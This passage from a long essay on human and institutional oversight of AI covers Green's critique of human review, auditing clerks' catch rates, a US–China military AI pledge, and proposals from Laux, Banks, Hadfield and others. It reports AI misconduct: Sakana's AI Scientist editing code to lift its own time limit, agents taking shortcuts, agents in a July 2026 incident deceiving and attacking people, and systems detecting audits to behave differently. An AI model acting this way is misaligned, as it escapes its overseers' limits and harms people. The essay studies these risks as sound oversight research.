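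The second flaw is that the promise of human oversight makes people more willing to accept a bad algorithm. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway.

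Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet he had admitted that the system misidentified people 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that a human would review.

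In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend their algorithms. But the cases don't show that the officials would have given up the algorithms without that defence, and some might have automated the decisions completely. The second flaw is therefore plausible but less well supported than the first.

### Moving the burden to institutions

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want to abolish human review, ban all government algorithms or leave decisions to machines.

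The agency would first justify the algorithm in writing. It shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

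Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Under most of the policies in the survey, an agency can point to an official with the power to overrule the algorithm, and critics have to show that the official doesn't use that power well. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that such officials catch enough errors. If policymakers would trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrode it, he thinks they should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

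The proposal could unfairly hold algorithms to a higher standard than the officials they assist. An agency's current decisions may be slow and inconsistent, but it can keep making them without proving that they are good. A fair review would compare the algorithm with existing practice, not with a perfect official. The evidence may also go out of date. Reviewers who did well in a two-month trial may become less attentive over two years, and a supplier may update the model after the public has approved it. A single approval at the start would miss both changes, so the agency would need to keep testing. Green accepts that better design might improve human oversight, but he doubts that it can fix the basic problem that agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than people and then ask people to check the predictions.

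### A clerk who nearly always agrees

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to write a legal duty that guarantees good judgement. A benefits office uses software that recommends whether to continue or stop each claimant's payments. A clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations a month and confirms 980.

Her employer can easily produce evidence that it meets the requirements. The clerk has a training certificate, her job description gives her the authority to overrule the software, and her screen has an override button and a warning about automation bias. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document human oversight often point only to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

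Neither this evidence nor the 98% agreement rate shows whether the clerk exercises judgement. In each row below, she confirms 980 recommendations and overrides 20.

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrides | Right ones she overrides | Wrong decisions after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 1 | 19 | 68 |

In the first row, she reviews a good system perfectly. In the second, she catches 40% of the errors. In the third, she overrides at random, and claimants would be better off with the software alone, which would have made only 50 wrong decisions.

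Some of the guidance in Green's survey nevertheless warns that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but a fixed limit on it would be a poor rule. If the office's clerks had to override 10% of recommendations, and only 50 in 1,000 were wrong, even a perfect clerk would have to reverse 50 correct ones in every 1,000 to meet the target.

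A law could require clerks to give written reasons, but its effect would depend largely on which decisions need them. Green mentions that officials in Allegheny County had to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule makes careless overrides less likely, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than overriding it. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove that difference in effort, though a busy clerk could paste the same paragraph into hundreds of cases.

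An inspector could test the clerk's judgement more directly by having a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations. The sample would have to be large. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 200 cases will contain about 10 errors. If the clerk had caught four of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Measuring it to within 10 percentage points would take about 1,800 cases. Planting known errors among her cases would take less work, though the office would have to make sure that no real claimant lost money as a result.

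Both tests also need a correct answer to compare the clerk's with. There usually is one when the question is whether a claimant's income is above the legal limit, but there may not be when it is whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, and two conscientious officials could disagree. On questions like that, the law can require the clerk to hear the claimant and explain the decision, which serves the justificatory and dignity roles that Crootof and colleagues describe, but an inspector can't easily tell whether the clerk's judgement was right.

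*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly treats effective oversight under the AI Act as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", so future standards could require providers and deployers to measure catch rates. An inspector could verify that this testing was done, but such a standard still wouldn't create a duty to judge well.

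### Records, appeals and someone to sue

Even if the clerk catches nothing, the legal duty can help claimants after the decision. A claimant who is told that the office used AI knows there is something to question. The system's logs might show that the clerk confirmed her case in nine seconds, which would be good evidence that nobody considered it. Under the AI Act, people can complain to the authorities that enforce it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents. The GDPR also lets people seek compensation in court.

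The Act also puts its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. A police chief may publicly blame his officers, but an organisation that did not train its overseers properly has broken its own legal duty, whatever the overseers did.

These benefits depend on claimants using them, and Green's objection to human review after the decision applies here too. Many people accused by Michigan's benefit fraud software never saw the questionnaires it sent them. The best evidence will also be gone if the office deletes its logs after the six-month minimum and a tribunal hears the case in the ninth month. The logs cover only what the system records automatically, so they may show when the clerk clicked but not what she read or thought.

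A legal duty of this kind works best if someone other than the claimants also uses the records. A single claimant can't see that the clerk confirmed 980 cases out of 1,000, but an inspector with the logs can, and can then order the sampling described above. Green's proposal and the reply to it are compatible on this point, since an agency that had to justify its algorithm every year would need the same records.

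### Military decisions

"Meaningful human control" of weapons has wide support. It calls for more than a person pressing a button, but Green notes there is no consensus on exactly what it requires. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The United States and China addressed human involvement in military AI decisions in November 2026, though only in general terms. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that such decisions should involve humans. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

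Bessent gave two versions of the agreement that differ in meaning. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Read literally, that would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander could comply with that by ordering an operation and leaving software to choose every target.

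Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. At the meeting, Xi called more broadly for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how the military commitment would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

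China and the United States put some understandings in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no commitment to human control of military decisions. The channel could be useful if one side believed that the other's software had started an attack by itself.

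The November agreement leaves open what makes an operation "major", whether being "involved" requires the power to refuse, and how either country could verify the other's compliance. Verification may be the hardest to settle. An inspector can ask a benefits office for its logs, but neither military is likely to show its rival a record of who approved an attack and how long they took to decide.

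## The argument for social technology over code

An inspector who samples a benefits clerk's decisions, or a tribunal that hears appeals against them, can restrain the clerk's office without approving every decision. Several authors want AI oversight to rely much more on arrangements like these and less on an engineer clicking "approve".

Courts, audits and voting rules are social technologies, which are arrangements among people designed to shape conduct from outside the machine. A bank can protect its vault with a physical technology, such as a thicker door, or a social one, such as a rule that nobody may hold both keys. The rule works only if each keyholder expects to be penalized for lending out a key.

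Economists use the word "institution" for much the same thing. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) borrows Douglass North's definition of an institution as a "humanly devised constraint that structures human interaction", which covers laws and customs as well as the means of enforcing them. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, uses the word even more broadly. She includes office conversations about whether it was all right for a colleague to leave the milk out, because such conversations have rules too.

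An approval gate is already partly a social technology. Software holds back an action, such as a deletion, until someone approves it, but the company decides who may approve it, whether her manager will support a refusal, and what happens to her if she approves carelessly. The proposal is that oversight should depend mainly on arrangements like these, inside and outside the company, and less on the step in the software.

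### Two similar ideas

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call AI itself a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracies. A language model connects its user to the people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. All these systems handle complexity by keeping a few features of the world and dropping the rest, as in a price, a census category or a model's internal representation of a word.

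This account of AI gives people who want to rely on institutions a reason for caution, though it doesn't imply any view on who should oversee AI. Farrell and Shalizi point out that bureaucracies and markets often look monstrous to those on the wrong side of the power relations they create. They also explain that a statistical model trained to do well on average does worse in rare situations. A records office with a standard form could likewise overlook a database that people use once a year, as the server agent did.

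Chai proposes building something like an institution inside an AI system. Chai compares today's training methods, which correct a model's outputs one by one, to policing a city without property rights or traffic laws, where officers would have to watch every interaction. When property rights are clear and contracts are enforceable, people usually gain more from cooperation than from conflict, and the police can concentrate on exceptions. To create similar conditions in an AI system, Chai would divide it into five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) that compete for computing resources, so that behaving well is each module's most advantageous strategy.

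People would still choose the modules, set the rules of competition and monitor the results. But this approach counts as code in the sense used here, because the relationships that produce good behaviour would be between pieces of software, and a company could redesign them just as it could remove an approval gate.

Some proposals combine social technology with code. *Institutional AI* (2026) would constrain agents while they work, through a "governance graph" and a network of people and other agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) specifies sixteen institutions to keep order in a society of AI agents and maintain human oversight of them. These are social technologies to the extent that people hold the important positions.

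### Four premises

The argument for relying on social technology has four premises:

1. What a human in the loop supplies (restraint, correction and accountability) comes from relations among people.
2. Code can enforce that someone gave approval, but not that anyone judged.
3. Whoever runs the code can remove the gate.
4. Societies already restrain powerful agents without inspecting each act.

The conclusion is that institutions should carry the overseer's role.

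Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Several authors hold one or two of the premises, and most of them want institutions to work alongside technical safeguards. Others hold something like the conclusion in general terms. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, writing for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, argues that programming safety into models and software is not enough, because harm arises from how a model interacts with people, other systems and its surroundings. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute describes safety as a human problem "to be wisely managed" and warns against treating it as purely technical. Both are reasons not to rely on code alone, which is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion.

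Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. The second and third describe weaknesses of code, but institutions may share them. The fourth is about people and organisations, and what restrains them may not restrain AI systems.

### What people bring to a loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, expects a human in the loop to correct the system's mistakes and to be accountable for them. Accountability depends on relations among people, since a person is accountable only if someone else can question them. Correction depends less on these relations. Anthropic's classifier has no colleagues or reputation, but it stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Still, the facts needed to correct a mistake often come from other people. The engineer at the gate, for example, could have learned about the tax return only from the finance team or its records.

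*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The output alone isn't enough to judge whether such a result is acceptable, because that depends on standards of method that scientists work out among themselves and defend to their peers. Passi and Singh conclude that oversight is as much a problem of communication between people as one of control over AI. This supports the first premise for correction as well as accountability, though it gives technical control an equal part in oversight.

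Some people who argue for keeping humans in the loop mean a loop as large as a supply chain, an army or a government. They worry about races to the bottom. For example, if one country cuts its taxes to attract rich companies, others have to follow, and all of them end up with lower taxes than they wanted. They argue that the many people in these systems keep such races from getting worse, because they have some influence and care about those they deal with. For instance, a worker can object to a dangerous instruction, and a soldier can refuse to fire.

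On this view, how safely software can replace a person depends on that person's position in the system. The system can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between any two people who deal with each other. A data-entry clerk who deals only with her supervisor is a dot with a single line, which mathematicians call a leaf. Replacing her with software removes only one relationship. Other people are cut vertices, meaning that the diagram would fall into separate pieces without them. Replacing one of them removes several relationships and leaves groups with no person connecting them, so it is safer to automate the leaves first. Where software does replace a connecting person, people on either side should have another way to reach each other, as when a supermarket with self-service checkouts keeps an assistant nearby.

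Suppose an administrator looked after the databases and took calls from the finance team before the company bought its server agent. If she was the only link between five engineers and six accountants, replacing her with the agent cut the connection between 30 pairs of people. Any accountant might have mentioned the tax return to her. An approval gate doesn't restore the connection, because the engineer at the gate receives commands from the agent and never hears from finance.

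But the diagram leaves out power. An engineer who works alone and decides which agents to release may have a single line on it, but automating her job could be very dangerous. The argument also depends on people caring about those they deal with, yet well-connected officials have run some cruel bureaucracies. And a considerate manager may lose business to a less considerate competitor. The diagram is a reasonable guide to where automation will cut off information and objections, but it can't show whether anyone would have objected.

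### Approval without judgement

The best evidence for the second premise is Anthropic's experiment, in which the gate worked but most of the coding testers approved a clearly dangerous command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluations of oversight measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, not just whether an approval button exists.

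Passi and Singh think AI agents make it more likely that oversight will be nominal, because users delegate discretion as well as action. An engineer who tells an agent to cut storage costs also lets it choose how, so to oversee it she would have to assess many choices she never saw it make. Passi and Singh therefore think the companies that build agents should make the agents' work easier to inspect and restrict, and the organisations that deploy them should give overseers time, training and authority. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly describe oversight as "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one".

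Code can do more than the second premise allows, though. It can insert known errors among the requests, or quiz the engineer before accepting her approval, as Schulman suggests. These tests measure judgement, if imperfectly. But code can't make the company respond to the results. If the engineer misses nine planted errors out of ten and her manager ignores the result, the gate will keep accepting her approvals.

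Institutions can't guarantee judgement either. A court of appeal can't observe whether a judge thought about a case. But a court does give the judge's reasons to the losing side, which will look for flaws in them, and a higher court can reverse the decision. Nobody looks for flaws in the engineer's approvals unless the company or a regulator appoints someone to do it. This advantage over a bare approval gate comes from having an opponent and an appeal, so institutions without them don't share it.

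### Who can remove the safeguard

Users of coding agents often switch off their own approval gates, and a company under pressure from competitors can do the same. Sometimes a system also tries to remove its own limits. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's program for automated research. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

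In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper makes a related argument about alignment, by which he means getting an AI system to serve its operators' intentions. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want, whether that is producing energy or destroying cities. Nuclear war remains a danger because of institutions rather than malfunctioning bombs.

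Casper expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, so some of the people who develop it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He also thinks few catastrophes will come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He would therefore prioritize building government capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters. He expects this work to be ongoing because no single success would make AI permanently safe.

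One critic replied to Casper that people's failure to follow good practices is no reason to stop developing them. The critic's example was high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses, which are worth inventing even if some researchers work in less secure ones. Casper agreed that technical solutions should exist, but complained that leading AI companies give them too much attention, and that progress on alignment also speeds up AI development and makes misuse easier. He added that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 is evidence against that last claim, since nobody had asked the agents to deceive or attack real people.

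Another critic doubted that the challenge is neverending, because humanity has a few decades at most before it hands over much of its influence to far more capable successors. Casper suspected that the disagreement was about whether human institutions would lose control to a small regime. The critic said that it wasn't, and that the successors could solve most of today's coordination problems by being smarter. Even if that is right, people have to get through those decades first, and they would need institutions to decide how the handover happens.

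The third premise is true of institutions as well as code. A board can dismiss its auditor, and the European Union postponed its own oversight duties when the standards weren't ready. However, removing an outside institution usually takes more people and is more visible. A company's chief engineer can switch off an approval gate in a minute without telling anyone, while repealing a law takes a public vote.

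Code can also be outside the company's control. Suppose the company pays a separate firm to store its backups, and that firm's software won't erase any copy for a year, even if the customer or its agent asks. Neither the engineer nor the server agent can remove this safeguard, even though it is code. The company chose the firm, and it can rely on the firm's promise because the contract and the law back it. Who can change the safeguard therefore matters more than whether it is code, and institutions are one way to give that power to someone else.

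### Restraint without inspection

Nobody reviews every decision a bank, a police officer or a large company makes, yet most of them follow most of the rules. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think AI should be governed the same way. They compare training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that this can't scale to billions of agents. They point out that societies rely on courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies rather than individual virtue. They call their alternative "institutional alignment" and want as much effort to go into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

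Hadfield gives the fullest account of how this works among people. She thinks most alignment research assumes that values are inside individual heads, so developers can collect them as data or write them down as principles, and train a model to match. In her view, this describes people poorly. A group classifies some behaviour as acceptable and some as unacceptable, and its members learn to predict the classification, follow it and punish those who don't. In hunter-gatherer camps, for example, anyone present when food arrives gets to eat, but someone who never contributes may face criticism or expulsion. Because people can count on such rules, one person can specialise in fetching water while another gathers berries.

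As groups became larger and more varied, they needed authorities such as elders and, eventually, courts to settle doubtful cases. Hadfield infers that giving an AI model a written constitution isn't enough. Phrases like "due process" are deliberately general, and they need institutions with rules about who may argue, what counts as evidence and how to resolve disagreements. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her talk published by ICML, states that human societies align behaviour through shared classifications, without needing everyone to have the same innate preferences.

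The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer law to values*. He argues that someone who had to leave her country would look for another where she could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and wouldn't choose by comparing surveys of people's values. Hanson applies the same standard to robots. He thinks that what they want matters little if they settle disputes under a law that humans also accept and get what they want through trade. A reader objected that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other values too.

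Rahwan adds that societies regulate people by judging their behaviour against standards, without looking at their brains. He suggests that an auditor could likewise test a hiring program without reading its source code, by sending it invented job applications to see whether irrelevant details change its answers. He recognises that an AI system might detect an audit and behave differently, much as some cars contained "defeat devices" that let them pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road. He concludes that auditors have to monitor systems in real use. This takes considerably more work than an occasional test, but less than approving each decision.

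### Slow institutions and fast machines

The most obvious objection to relying on institutions is that they are slow and depend on human labour, like the reviewer they are meant to replace. Air France and Airbus were convicted almost seventeen years after Flight 447 crashed. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

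Proponents reply that institutions need less labour per decision, because the prospect of a penalty affects even decisions that nobody inspects. Suppose a company would save €50,000 a year by dropping human review, and auditors would catch it in one year out of ten. Any fine above €500,000 would, on average, cost the company more than it saved. The regulator can influence every company by auditing only a tenth of them each year, and an audit need not cost more when an agent takes more actions.

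This calculation assumes that the company can pay. A start-up with €100,000 in the bank has little more to fear from a fine of €5 million than from one of €100,000. A fine also can't restore a deleted database or undo a death. Institutions can make companies more careful beforehand, but something else has to stop an irreversible act as it happens. Rahwan accepts that society's oversight is slower than an operator's and resembles public feedback on legislation more than feedback on individual decisions.

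Competition is a different difficulty. Christiano doubts that society could cope with a tenfold efficiency gap. If ignoring the rules is profitable enough, companies will lobby against them, evade them or move abroad. This is a serious objection to relying on institutions alone, but the same pressure would lead companies to drop a voluntary approval gate even sooner. A law at least applies to a company's domestic competitors too, so complying puts the company at less of a disadvantage. The race to the bottom between countries remains, and making safe systems cheaper may help more there than another rule.

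### Penalties that may not move a machine

People follow rules partly because they dislike fines, prison and disgrace. An AI agent may not care about these, in which case the fourth premise doesn't apply to it. Rahwan wrote that until someone finds a way to punish algorithms, it is hard to think of an alternative to having an accountable human.

One reply is to punish the people who run the agent. A company that has to pay for the damage its server agent causes will restrict what the agent can do, whatever its goals. This works only while the company can control the agent. Someone must also be able to trace the agent to its owner, which may be difficult if it copies itself or works through other agents.

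Hadfield would instead build AI that responds to social rules. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines her idea of "normative competence" as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Her laboratory is investigating whether an AI agent that joins an established group learns the rules better if it is told to pay attention to what the others punish. She calls some of these rules "silly rules" because their content is arbitrary and they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A newcomer can't deduce them from general principles, so it has to observe the group.

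An agent that is good at predicting punishment may also be good at avoiding detection. Normative competence is therefore useful only if the agent also has some reason to comply, which needn't be fear of a penalty. In the simulated replays of the July incident, an explicit prohibition was usually enough to stop Mythos 5's attack without any punishment. Rules can evidently affect some machines directly, but a law against attacking strangers requires more reliable compliance than this.

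The objection is strongest for AI systems that are far more powerful than people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, begins with a simple condition. If *V* is what a person's property is worth to the AI, *C* is the cost of taking it, and *P* is the value of anything the person might produce with it, the AI gains by taking the property whenever

*V* − *C* > *P*.

As AI becomes more capable, *C* is likely to fall, and *P* may become small compared with what the AI could do with the same resources. The essay's author doubted that law could protect people in that situation, but later became somewhat more hopeful. Hanson hopes that robots will need law to keep the peace among themselves. If they use the same law with humans, people could live off their property like pensioners in a prosperous foreign country.

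But robots could also keep the peace under a law that protects only robots. Many human legal systems have protected their own members while allowing them to take land from outsiders. Hanson's hope is more plausible if people and robots share institutions from the start, so that excluding humans would mean breaking rules the robots also rely on. Even then, somebody must be able to enforce those rules when breaking them is worthwhile.

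### Institutions staffed by AI

If AI systems do the work of companies and governments, people may be too slow to audit them. Evans and colleagues argue that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can't police AI-assisted trading by hiring business graduates with spreadsheets. They suggest governments will need AI systems of their own. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a judicial AI might examine whether another branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Humans would remain in the loop, working alongside AI in the same institutions but in different roles.

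This proposal puts the first premise in tension with the fourth. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, independent of who occupies them. If so, software could fill those roles, and the restraint institutions provide wouldn't have to come from relations among people. Anyone who thinks restraint does depend on those relations has to explain what a human judge adds. She can refuse an order that offends her conscience, and she has to live in the society her judgments affect. A well-designed AI judge might also refuse, but whoever controls its training could change that more easily than a government could change the minds of a thousand judges.

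AI auditors would also bring back the problem that institutions were meant to solve, because the official who supervises an AI auditor may have hundreds of reports to approve and no independent way to check them. If the auditor and the system it audits come from the same company, they may miss the same faults. Evans and colleagues partly address this by having separate branches of government and private companies check one another, on the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This would help only if the branches' AI systems are substantially different from one another and people hold the positions with the power to replace those systems.

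### When institutions decide and code enforces

The case for institutions tends to neglect that code can enforce a rule even when officials give in to pressure. An inspector may take a bribe, and an engineer may approve a deletion because a senior manager shouts at her. Software that checks for a backup before any deletion will block one that lacks it, whoever has approved it. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025) cites the slogan "Code Is Law", which expressed software's power to govern people online, and pairs it with "Law Informs Code", the idea that law can help direct AI towards human goals.

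The two slogans suggest a middle position, in which institutions set the rules and code enforces them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) takes this view of technical systems that would identify who is behind an agent, influence how it interacts with the world, and detect and remedy its harmful actions. It calls them "a platform for policies and norms", not a complete solution.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield and Casper, develop the position furthest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want developers to design AI systems that comply with laws made by legitimate institutions, even where those laws don't yet apply to AI. For instance, a system that markets a product would avoid claims that would be fraudulent if a person made them. Technical measures or legal sanctions could enforce compliance. Kolt and colleagues prefer public law to the policies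 that AI companies write for their own models, because companies often choose their principles without much public scrutiny. They treat legal compliance as a minimum standard for acceptable behaviour and don't want it to replace the regulation of AI companies.

This approach might have saved the finance team's database. If the law requires the company to keep its tax records for several years, an agent designed to follow the law would have had a reason to check for them before deleting anything. It would first have needed to know which law applied, and Kolt and colleagues point out that this could depend on where the agent operates, where its servers are, or where its owner or the people it affects live.

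Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop" is an earlier version of the same division of labour. He thinks a human in the loop is suitable when everyone agrees on the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot to land a plane safely. But an algorithm that controls millions of cars also distributes risk between passengers and pedestrians. No single operator has the authority to choose that distribution, so society has to decide which values to favour and who should bear the burdens. Rahwan summarises society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract.

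Societies already make such decisions when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would eliminate road deaths, but nobody could drive, so regulators look for a compromise and adjust it as they learn. Rahwan and his co-authors collected over 30 million answers from the public about how self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas. Rahwan doesn't think opinion surveys are enough, since the public can't be expert in every policy. But he argues that experts can't dictate a society's values either, and that the public's values should influence the measures used to judge both experts and algorithms.

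Translating a decision into code can change it. Rahwan notes that even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions, so a legislature that requires a fair hiring program leaves much of the decision to the programmer. Hadfield's point about constitutions also applies here, since general words need an institution to interpret them in each new case. Institutions need to hear disputes about what the software did and be able to get it changed, rather than decide once and leave the rest to software.

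They also need to find out whether the software still enforces the rule. Suppose a company's board decides that no agent may delete data without a backup. An engineer could add an exception for "temporary" files, and a year later the agent might classify the finance database as temporary. The board would still believe the rule protected the database. An auditor could discover the problem by asking the agent to delete a test database without a backup, as long as the engineer who wrote the exception didn't also choose the test.

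Some conflicts between rules will remain however well the code works. A former customer may have a legal right to have the company erase her data, including backups, while the board's rule forbids deleting every copy. Software can hold the data in the meantime, but the board or a court has to decide which rule takes priority.

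## Institutions that could do the overseer's work

A company's board can decide that no agent may delete data without a backup, but the board won't be watching when the agent reaches step 212. Someone still has to check the agent's work, and someone else has to check that person. Scholars, older industries and one government have designed ways to do this, but most cover only part of the job.

### Distrusting the overseer

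Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His proposal, "institutionalised distrust", borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. People can risk trusting an official because elections, courts and limited terms protect them if the official turns out to be bad.

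Laux separates first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before the system issues it, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. Baum and Laux later developed this distinction into their causal test for who is in the loop. If a hospital uses software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, the radiologist who makes the diagnosis is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who reviews past diagnoses is a second-degree one. Laux offers six principles for organising oversight, written mainly for public bodies.

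The principle of justification requires the hospital to show that both people can do their jobs. It could give its radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, add wrong markings to some of them, and count how many the radiologists correct. The auditor may need statistical training more than a full medical education, because she looks for biases across many patients. Laux also wants evidence on how incentives and motivation affect overseers. He has no formula for rewarding them, but if the tests showed that paying radiologists per scan made them careless, the hospital should stop paying them that way.

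The auditor should examine cases where the radiologist agreed with the software as well as cases where she overruled it. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of agreements to check for rubber-stamping. They cite a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Another principle is to have groups make decisions, as juries do, so that one corrupt or careless member can't decide alone. If three radiologists were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The gain would be smaller if all three had seen the same wrong marking. Laux thinks a group of two is almost always too small to benefit from pooling judgements, so he suggests that the EU add a third person to its two-person check on biometric matches if the aim is to improve accuracy.

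Two of the principles apply only to second-degree overseers. An auditor should serve for a limited period, because one who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the hospital or the software's supplier. A second auditing body with similar technical skill should be able to check the first, so that neither has too much power. The remaining principles concern patients and the public. Patients should be able to appeal or sue when oversight fails. The hospital should publish how its oversight works, how well its radiologists did in the tests, and whether its auditor relies on AI.

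The proposal aims to catch errors and to give patients good reasons to trust the hospital. Laux expects it to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure it will make them more competent. Auditors on limited terms, for example, leave just as they have learned the job. He argues from democratic theory and doesn't test the six principles together. The lack of a test is typical of the field, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on artificial laboratory tasks.

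Liability can also backfire. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that many American states require doctors to consult before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The supplier insists that its score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A hospital that punished radiologists only for wrongly overruling the software would likewise give them a reason to defer to it. Audits also come too late to help a patient sent home with a missed bleed.

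### Humans around the loop

Laux's principles mostly guard against the overseer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, focuses more on whom the overseer can talk to. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises from networks of interactions and isn't just something an individual possesses. She concludes that oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use an AI system have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect.

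A radiologist who was unsure about a scan might once have asked a colleague, but she may not bother if the software gives her a precise risk score. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. Banks expects people who work with such systems to become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues. That is a reasonable worry about chatbots, but the study didn't involve software that marks scans.

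To apply Banks's account, the hospital could give radiologists time each week to discuss difficult cases together. The developers would visit the department to see how people work, and the radiologists would help them correct the data and monitor the model. Patients would have a way to report a diagnosis that didn't fit their symptoms. Managers are not one of her three groups, but they would have to allow time for all this.

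These relationships mainly improve what the overseer knows. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides some support for this idea. It describes three experiments by teams of one human and several AI agents. In 59–68% of corrections, at least two participants were involved in introducing, identifying or fixing the error. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong structure in the sample, and two agents then found and corrected a bias in how the team was collecting data. But 40–55% of corrections involved more than one AI agent, so much of this cooperation was between agents. In a workshop described by AlgoSoc, participants were asked to consider healthcare and welfare systems from the viewpoint of a developer, an overseer or an affected person. The workshop explored how differently these groups understand fairness,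 but didn't test whether bringing them together prevents harm.

Conversation is also too slow to stop a deletion that takes a second. Colleagues who get on well may be reluctant to report one another's mistakes, which is a reason to keep Laux's auditor.

### Rules from dangerous industries

For decades, some industries have had detailed rules for people who supervise machines. Crootof and colleagues describe three sets of American rules as they stood in 2022, all meant to prevent accidents.

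The railway rules are the most specific. For systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident, designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time. She must get adequate warning before she has to act, and the system must show her what it did and why. Its messages may use no more than seven colours, with urgent information in the centre of her view. Companies have to keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. The regulations also cover training and fatigue management plans.

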